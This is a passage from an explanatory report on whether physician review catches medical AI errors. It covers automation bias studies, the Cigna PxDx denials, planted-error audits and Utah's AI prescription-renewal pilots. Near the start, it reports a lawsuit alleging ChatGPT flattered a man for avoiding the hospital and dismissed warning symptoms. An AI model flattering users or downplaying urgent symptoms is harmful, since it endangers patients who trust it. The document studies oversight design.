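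When he later wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, the chatbot allegedly called his choice "incredibly brave". Shortly before his collapse in July, he mentioned tenderness in his groin, and the chatbot replied that the tenderness was very likely minor. He then nearly died from blood clots in both lungs. According to the complaint, his doctors thought immobility had probably caused the clots and smaller clots might have caused some of his earlier symptoms.

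The complaint also says that emergency workers examined Winters after he became dizzy during a sermon on June 8 and told him he appeared stable. A single dizzy spell might not have triggered any sensible hard stop, but weeks of immobility, repeated near-fainting and then a new pain should have prompted a fresh assessment. As in the asthma cases, the danger lay in how the illness developed, which software that checks each message separately would miss. Winters also alleges that the chatbot's reminders to see a professional became rarer as he used it more, which is the opposite of what a patient with worsening symptoms needs.

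In Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. He added that treating chatbots as "the whole story" behind a medical outcome oversimplifies a larger problem and could keep people from useful tools. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February.

Winters wants damages and a court order requiring ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when someone needs immediate medical help. He also asks the court to pause ChatGPT Health until independent auditors find it safe. Ending the conversation would have stopped the advice about the recliner, but it could also have left him on the floor with no instructions. An order to stop routine advice, display emergency instructions and connect the user to a person would be safer.

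No court has yet tried his allegations, but a related dispute could affect them. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that one San Francisco judge is handling 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The company argues in those cases that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would protect it from the stricter rules of product liability. Winters relies partly on the same rules. In October, eight states also sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice and encourage self-harm, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and other protections for young users.

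### State laws on crisis protocols

Some states require chatbot companies to prepare for suicidal users. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. California's law on companion chatbots, in effect since January 2026, requires operators to have a similar protocol and publish it on their websites. From July 2027, it will also require them to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued.

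Both laws apply to chatbots that can act as companions, so they may cover a general chatbot that forms a continuing relationship with its users but may not cover a simple symptom checker. They cover suicide and self-harm but not heart attacks or asthma. Neither requires a person to read the conversation, so a company could comply with an automatic banner. California's count of referrals will show how often banners appear, but a company would have to follow up with users to learn whether anyone called.

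## Whether reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

Holding a dangerous answer for physician review protects the patient only if the physician notices the error. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people don't always review AI output effectively or consistently. The drug-interaction example used an invented 80% chance that the reviewer would catch an error. In some experiments, reviewers caught errors far less often.

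### How review becomes a formality

Automation bias is the tendency, even among careful people, to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. Suppose the AI drafts "Slightly high potassium is common. Mention it at your next appointment" for the man taking lisinopril. This sounds like something a sensible doctor would say, and a physician who reads it first is more likely to judge it on that basis. If they started from the lab result, they might instead think of his heart rhythm and ask about palpitations.

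The bias also applies to human advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

Reviewers are probably more likely to miss a mistake after a long run of correct outputs. If one draft in 100 is wrong and a physician reviews 60 a day, the physician will go nearly two days on average between errors, checking about 100 good drafts and changing nothing. When the queue is long, checking less thoroughly is an easy way to save time, and usually nothing bad happens.

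Reviewers will find errors harder to notice if they rely on a summary written by the AI, because the draft will agree with the summary even when the summary leaves something out. One g-AMIE note, for example, left out a patient's abdominal pain.

Reviewers who check one case at a time can't see some failures. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. According to Sánchez, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. A clinician can't learn these error rates from a single alert, so a company needs audits across many cases even if its reviewers are excellent.

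### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. They left the recommendations unchanged for the other half.

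The physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the gap was probably wider on the cases with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The course didn't fully protect the physicians from flawed advice, but the trial can't show how much it helped because all of them had taken it.

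Experience gives reviewers some protection against being misled by the AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
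|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. These figures don't predict how often reviewers would catch errors in a real product, because nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than a usable product would produce, and no patient depended on the result. Reviewers may try harder when a patient depends on them, but they may also stop looking when errors are rare.

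Reviewers can also miss what the AI misses. In another study Sánchez describes, 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it matters for health chatbots because most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found in AI plans were omissions.

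### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per case

A well-known example of hurried review comes from health insurance and predates today's chatbots. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for the test or procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

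According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, whereas five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 denials at a time. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

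One denial was for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The test had confirmed a deficiency, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer who had read the medical record found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

Cigna told the reporters that their account was "biased and incomplete". In a longer reply, Cigna says that PxDx only matches codes, uses no AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It says it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that the check happens after treatment, so nobody loses care. It also says its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, but doesn't say how long they take. A press release from Cigna (2023) also presents PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster.

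A federal judge let part of a proposed class action against Cigna proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when the two sides were asking for more time to gather evidence (*Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation*, 2026).

If simple matching gives the correct result for most claims, as Cigna says, then the doctor's signature added nothing to those claims. A doctor who spent one second on van Terheyden's claim could not have found the mistake. A physician who approves AI drafts at that speed would add just as little, and an approved draft could affect the patient's treatment as well as the bill.

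### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and found two problems.

People mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require. They follow bad algorithmic advice, override good advice, and can't reliably tell the difference. Yet the policies make flawed algorithms easier to defend. When critics object to a system's serious mistakes, an agency can reply that a person checks every decision. The agency then adopts a system it might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. If the system harms someone, the blame tends to fall on the worker who missed the mistake rather than the people who built or bought it.

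Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then democratically review and approve the justification and evidence.

Green was writing about governments, but a health company can use the same defense. If it promises that a licensed physician checks every diagnosis, regulators and customers may stop asking how often the AI is wrong. Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that a clinician's involvement may also weaken a European patient's legal claim to an explanation, because the decision may no longer count as purely automated.

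The argument is strongest where the AI would not be used without the promise of oversight. Consumer health AI is often already used without a clinician checking its answers, and in those cases even a weak check can be worth having. With the earlier invented figures, an unreviewed drug-interaction answer does $500 of harm on average. A reviewer who catches only 20% of errors prevents $100 of that harm at a cost of $15. But $400 of harm remains, so the company should not present the review as a reason to trust the answer.

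### When the physician makes the answer worse

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that physicians who oversee AI may soon lower the quality of care. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their reasoning that once an AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who "corrects" it will often replace a right answer with a wrong one. They add that people, especially experts, tend to distrust an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

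The best-known evidence comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why access to GPT-4 helped so little, but the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

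Studies from other fields show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone.

The same researchers now update that work with AI agents that find and read new studies of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers in its October 2026 results. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. Where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. The results varied widely, and the tasks ranged far beyond medicine.

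Reviews of clinical studies show more mixed results. According to Medical Economics, a review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that physicians with AI didn't always beat AI alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of the studies reported benefits from people and AI working together, but usually on short-term measures rather than patients' health.

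Physicians can also work well with AI when the task is to find something in an image. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI also cut the reading work by 44%. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it doesn't refute Emanuel and colleagues.

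Most of these experiments differ from pre-release review in how the AI's output is used. In Goh and colleagues' trial, the physicians wrote the answers and could ignore the AI. In pre-release review, the AI's draft stays as it is unless the reviewer changes it. If the reviewer approves everything, patients therefore get the same answers they would get from the AI alone, but later. Review makes the answers worse overall only if the reviewer spoils good drafts more often than they fix bad ones.

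Let *p* be the chance that a draft is wrong and *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects the error, as before, and let *h* be the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct draft. If all errors do equal harm, review improves the answers when

p × d > (1 − p) × h.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 70% of wrong drafts. If 20% of drafts are wrong, review does more harm than good once the reviewer spoils more than 17.5% of the good ones. If only 1% are wrong, that limit falls to 0.7%, or about one good draft in 140. The same reviewer, behaving the same way, can therefore improve a weak AI's output overall but make a strong AI's worse. In Google's g-AMIE trial, for example, edits spoiled more diagnoses than they improved.

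However, some errors do more harm than others. A reviewer who stops one potentially fatal answer can make up for many clumsy edits, and the average scores in these studies are weak evidence about such rare cases. A sensible compromise is to make it easy for reviewers to stop a draft and call the patient, but to ask for a reason or a second opinion before they replace the AI's diagnosis.

### Ways to improve review

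Reviewers can't anchor on the AI's draft if they write down their own opinion before they see it, but trials don't clearly show that this improves results. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, physicians scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

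The review of 52 clinical studies, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Peng Liu, Jiaxin Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also found that clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output together. But this gain is in average scores, which rise when clinicians rely on an AI that is usually right. The purpose of review is to catch the cases in which it is wrong.

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers can influence the AI's. When physicians gave the AI their answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A product that asks an AI for a second opinion should therefore hide the reviewer's opinion from it.

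Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes reviewers time, so a company might require it for one case in 20. That would give the company some independent opinions to compare with the AI's and keep reviewers in practice. Sánchez describes a Polish study in which experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics adopted AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two three-month periods, so something else may have caused the drop.

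The raw transcript matters because the AI's summary can omit the same facts as its draft. g-AMIE's cockpit showed the conversation beside the note. Reasoning supports this practice more than trials do, and a busy reviewer may not read the transcript anyway. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography and colonoscopy because it marks a spot that a clinician can check at a glance, while checking a written diagnosis can take as much thought as making one. Software could make written drafts easier to check by linking each statement to the message or lab result behind it. Links can't reveal a symptom that the draft ignores, so the reviewer should also read the patient's messages, which are usually much shorter than the whole conversation.

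A second reviewer can catch errors the first one misses, but the benefit is smaller when both tend to miss the same errors, as it is with two AI models. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, both miss 9% if their misses are independent and about 14% if the correlation between them is 0.25. The second reviewer should therefore work from the transcript without seeing the first reviewer's decision.

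A cheaper way to help reviewers catch mistakes is to have other AI models rate the advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of them. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points. Models may spot deliberately inserted errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. If the rating models share ChatGPT's mistake, they could give it a green light and make a physician trust it more.

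A minimum review time is easy to enforce, but a reviewer can wait 60 seconds without reading anything. The minimum also lengthens the queue unless the company hires more reviewers. Review time is more useful as a warning sign. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial spent 10 to 11 minutes on a case, including writing their answers. A physician who routinely approves diagnoses in 10 seconds is probably not checking them, and the company should find out whether the cause is the reviewer, the screen or the workload.

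Finally, reviewers need the authority to overrule the AI. In *Human review*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) expects organizations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, independence, and influence over senior decisions. This is regulatory guidance, not an experimental result. A company could undermine a reviewer's authority by letting them approve with one click, requiring a written explanation for each rejection, and counting cases cleared on a monthly scorecard. Disagreeing with the AI would then take more work and could lower the reviewer's score. Asking for a short reason for approvals too would make the effort more equal and discourage reviewers from approving a draft only because the AI wrote it.

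### What planted errors can measure

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate could mean the AI is accurate or nobody is checking it. If reviewers override 2% of drafts, the AI may be wrong 2% of the time and the reviewers catch every error, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and they catch one error in five. Sánchez adds that a low rate can also come from easy cases or a system that gives reviewers no chance to disagree, and that a high rate can reflect fatigue with alerts. The agreement rates from Utah's prescription pilots are ambiguous in the same way.

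A company can estimate how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes by mixing drafts with known mistakes into the review queue. If it plants 50 errors and reviewers catch 35, their estimated detection rate is 70%. With only 50 errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 81%.

Planting errors also lets the company estimate how many real errors reached patients. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 real drafts and correctly override 200. If they catch 70% of errors, there were about 200 ÷ 0.7 = 286 errors, so about 86 reached patients. Without the planted errors, the company would know only about the 200 that reviewers caught.

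The planted errors should be as hard to spot as the AI's real mistakes. If they are more obvious, such as a dose 100 times too high, the estimated detection rate will be too high. The company should copy mistakes that audits have found, including missing symptoms and missing advice. It should also plant errors rarely, because reviewers who expect one in every tenth draft will read more carefully than usual. At a rate of one in 100, planting 50 errors takes 5,000 reviews. At five minutes each, that is about 10 weeks of full-time work for one reviewer.

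Planted drafts should use invented patients or old, anonymized cases, so no real patient waits while a reviewer handles a test. The release gate must block these drafts even if a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", in which an organization gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

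The company should also include some drafts that a panel of clinicians has already judged correct. If reviewers make many of these worse, the company has found the problem that worries Emanuel and colleagues, which a detection rate alone would not show.

Results for each type of error are more useful than a single score. If reviewers catch nine out of ten wrong doses but only two out of ten missing symptoms, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help much. The company could instead have software compare the patient's messages with the draft and highlight any symptom the draft doesn't mention.

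## Reducing review as evidence of safety builds up

Once a company knows how often its AI is wrong and how often reviewers notice, it can consider reviewing less. Physicians' time is expensive, and waiting for approval delays treatment. But the company may reduce review on too little evidence, or fail to restore it when something changes. Utah has written rules for reducing review into its agreements with companies whose AI renews prescriptions.

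Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can grant *regulatory mitigation*, which sets aside or adjusts a rule for one company for a limited time, partly to learn whether the rule should change. The first medical agreement went to Doctronic. The parties signed it, still titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the AI went live in January 2026. The state's licensing division agreed that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorize prescription renewals. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow this either, but the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

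### How Doctronic's AI renews a prescription

Lisinopril is one of about 190 drugs on the agreement's approved list, or *formulary*. If the man with high potassium ran out of tablets in Utah, he would go through these steps:

1. He creates a free account and proves his identity through an outside verification company.
2. He photographs his pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to his identity.
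3. Doctronic checks Surescripts, a national network of prescription records, for a more recent prescription.
4. The AI asks what he takes the drug for, whether it works, and whether he has side effects, allergies, new symptoms or other medicines. It also asks about recent changes in his health and whether he has had the appropriate lab tests.
5. The AI applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
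6. The renewal goes to his pharmacy with a label that identifies it as AI-generated. In the first phase, a physician has to approve it before this step.

The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose, or renew a controlled substance or any drug outside the formulary. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a Utah-licensed clinician in person or by video.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) adds that the formulary leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and drugs that need routine lab monitoring. The last exclusion seems inconsistent with the formulary's inclusion of lisinopril, because doctors usually check potassium and kidney function periodically in patients who take it. Surescripts shows which drugs the man has collected but not his lab results, so the AI may never receive his potassium results unless he mentions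 them.

A case goes to a physician automatically if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, if the case exceeds preset complexity limits, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. Pharmacists can send any AI renewal to a Utah-licensed Doctronic physician through a direct channel, and patients can ask for a physician at any point. But if the software can't confirm a patient's identity or read the label, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. That may be enough to resolve a problem with a blurry photo, but it isn't enough for a patient who has just run out of medication.

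Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, which the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents as a guarantee that an accountable practitioner is behind each order. However, the agreement shields that physician from several kinds of licensing discipline if they only lend their name to AI renewals and never deal with the patient. Patients can still sue, but in the later phases a renewal may carry a physician's name without anyone having reviewed the case.

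### The three phases

Doctronic's agreement moves from pre-release review to retrospective review of every case, then to audits of a sample. Utah's second agreement, with the virtual psychiatric clinic Legion Health, follows the same pattern but adds pass marks, according to a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

| Phase | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Review before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients; since changed to 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests, with more than 98% agreement |
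| 2. Review of every case afterward | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement |
| 3. Review of a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Random monthly sample |

Press reports give different numbers for Doctronic, partly because the state amended the agreement. Originally, the whole formulary could move into phase two after 250 patients. According to the office's FAQ as of late October 2026, each medication group advances separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves.

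Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in phase two. The signed agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase, and the FAQ lists no amendment to this requirement. Ten percent is the top of the range for phase three.

The amendment counts prescriptions instead of patients, so someone who renews three drugs now counts three times. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. The state learns less from three renewals for one patient than from three for different patients, because an AI that makes a mistake in taking one person's history may repeat it each time.

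The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including the agreement rate, the share of requests the AI approves and, later, patient satisfaction and speed. It doesn't set a minimum agreement rate. The office can therefore weigh the results as a whole, but it has to decide what is good enough after seeing them, while the company waits to expand.

### Legion Health's hard stops

Legion's AI may renew only non-controlled psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, for patients who are stable on them. Benzodiazepines and antipsychotics are off the list. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects any of the following:

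- Suicidal thoughts
- Severe side effects
- Signs of mania, which an antidepressant can trigger in someone with bipolar disorder
- Pregnancy
- A request for human review

Doctronic's agreement describes its automatic triggers in more general terms, such as complexity beyond "predetermined safety thresholds". Legion's named conditions are easier to audit, because a reviewer can read a conversation and see whether the patient mentioned a pregnancy. But a hard stop depends on the information the AI receives, and a patient who wants the tablets may deny suicidal thoughts.

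Legion's pass marks are strict. More than 98% agreement over 250 requests allows at most four disagreements, and more than 99% over 1,000 allows at most nine. Still, if physicians would disagree with 3% of an AI's decisions in the long run, it would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first test by luck. It would almost certainly fail the second, but by then its renewals would already have reached patients.

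### What counts as agreement

In May, the state published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

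*Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave the 97% figure and called the results "very reasonable". TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gave 91%. Both figures are correct, but the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

The results also allow a rough estimate of a stricter measure, the share of recommendations that both physicians would approve. Both had doubts in 3% of cases, and only the first had doubts in another 6%. If the second physician had reviewed every case and raised doubts as often as the first, only the second would have had doubts in a further 6%. Both would then have approved about 85% of the recommendations.

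| Who has to agree with the AI | Agreement rate |
|---|---|
| At least one of two physicians | 97% |
| The first physician | 91% |
| Both physicians | About 85% (estimate) |

The 97% figure is how often at least one physician would have accepted the renewal. The 91% figure is more useful for deciding whether to stop reviewing, because one physician normally decides on a renewal. For a drug such as a blood thinner, requiring both physicians to accept would be reasonable. None of the three rates would meet Legion's 98% mark, so Legion's result could depend heavily on how the state counts a disagreement.

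*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is a fair comparison, since physicians differ on how much information they want before a renewal. But this agreement doesn't show that the renewals were safe, because the physicians and the AI could all be missing the same thing.

A disagreement is not necessarily an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report written after about three months, says that Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement, with ratings ranging from none to "minor-to-moderate", and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state thought the safeguards made harm to typical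 users unlikely.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the AI was right. The physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If that information left out the man's potassium, a physician could make the same mistake as the AI. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, which can expand only if its AI does well. Even if they judged every case honestly, automation bias could have affected them. The state has since begun an independent review.

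The sample was also small. If it covered 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the first physician's true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 86% and 94%.

The AI escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician, and reviewers judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state welcomed the caution and wrote that it wasn't "rushing" to reduce it. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would have escalated about 87 unnecessarily and recommended about 65 renewals that the first physician wanted to hold. Tuning the system to make fewer unnecessary escalations could easily lead it to recommend more renewals that a physician would hold.

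According to the office's FAQ, the agreements are written so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. But each escalation takes a physician's time, so a company that pays its physicians saves money when its AI escalates less often.

### How much a clean record can prove

If physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors, the AI may still make errors too rare to have appeared yet. When the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For large samples, that is approximately

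p = 3 ÷ n.

After 250 cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, and after 1,000 it could be as high as about 0.3%. At 1.2%, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 mistakes. Showing that fatal errors happen less than once in 10,000 renewals would take about 30,000 cases without one.

This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 70%, the limit after 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 1.7%. The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble those in the sample, which is why the amendment to Doctronic's agreement matters. Under the original rule, five of the first 250 patients might have been taking blood thinners. Five correct renewals are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%, yet blood thinners would have moved to phase two with everything else. The amendment requires 250 prescriptions in each group, which lowers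 the limit for each group to about 1.2%.

A monthly audit can also miss a persistent problem. Suppose the AI makes a certain mistake once in 200 renewals. The chance that an audit of 100 cases includes at least one example is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

If Doctronic processed 2,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 100 cases. The AI would make this mistake about 10 times a month, but most monthly audits would include no examples of it. After six months, reviewers would have a 95% chance of having seen at least one, but the AI would already have made about 60 wrong renewals.

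A percentage is therefore a poor way to set the size of an audit. For a drug group with 400 renewals a month, a 5% audit covers only 20 cases and has less than a 10% chance of including this mistake. It would be better to set a minimum number of cases for each group, and to check more cases where an error could do more harm.

### When to restore fuller review

Random audits work slowly, so some events should bring back fuller review immediately. Utah has such a rule for its newer *care pathway* pilots, in which an AI assesses a patient and recommends treatment. According to the office's FAQ, the company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours. The AI then stops working independently, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

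Doctronic's agreement has no automatic rule of this kind. The office can end the pilot at any time, for any reason, or demand a plan if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations. These powers are strong, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide to use them, perhaps while the company argues that one bad case was a coincidence.

A model update should also restore review, because the old results came from a different system. The agreement expects regular updates to Doctronic's guidelines and safety settings, but doesn't make them a reason to return to phase one. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned of "scope creep" in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget's summary, she is concerned that a company may be able to make major changes to an accepted tool with less scrutiny than at the start.

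The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Event | What the company does at once | What it needs before reducing review again |
|---|---|---|
| New model, instructions or escalation limits | Reruns stored cases and returns the affected tiers to pre-release review | A new set of reviewed cases, counted from zero |
| Severe harm or a missed hard stop | Returns that drug group to pre-release review, or every group if the cause is unclear | A known cause and a tested fix |
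| More disagreements in the monthly audit | Reviews all recent renewals of the same kind | Agreement back at its earlier level |
| New drug, patient group or source of records | Starts the new part in phase one | The same evidence as for the original drugs |
| Reviewers miss more planted errors | Asks other physicians to repeat recent audits | A better detection rate |

Restarting the full count after every small change would be excessive, because a company that updated its software monthly might never leave phase one and might put off fixing known faults. After a minor change, the company could instead rerun several hundred old cases and compare the decisions. But old conversations can't show how patients would answer a question that the new version asks differently, so physicians should still check the first new cases before release.

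Disagreements give an earlier warning of gradual changes than injuries do because they are more common. If physicians normally disagree with 3% of renewals, a company that audits 100 a month could restore fuller review whenever they disagree with eight or more. This rule would cause a false alarm in about one month in 100. If the true rate rose to 10%, the rule would have about a 79% chance of detecting the rise in the first month.

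The company also needs enough physicians to restore full review. At five minutes a case, reviewing 2,000 renewals a month takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time physician, while reviewing a 5% sample takes about eight. If the company no longer has the physician time for full review, its only safe choice is to pause renewals, and some patients may then run out of tablets.

### The medical board's call for suspension

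The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing physicians, learned of Doctronic's agreement only after the system was live. In a letter dated April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members called for the state to suspend the program immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a practitioner checks the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

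The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a physician was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. It also said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, Doctronic said it was following the process as designed.

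The reply was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board's medical argument applies mainly to the phases that follow. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians similarly objected to any system in which AI approves renewals without a physician's review at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that phased designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

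In its May memo, the office argued that ordinary renewals often get less attention than the board suggested in its letter. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider, so some would go without their medicine if renewals required more information.

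These are good reasons to compare the AI with real practice instead of an ideal physician. But the office concedes that the comparison has limits, since a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency physician can examine them. Missing lab results and records also matter most in long-term treatment.

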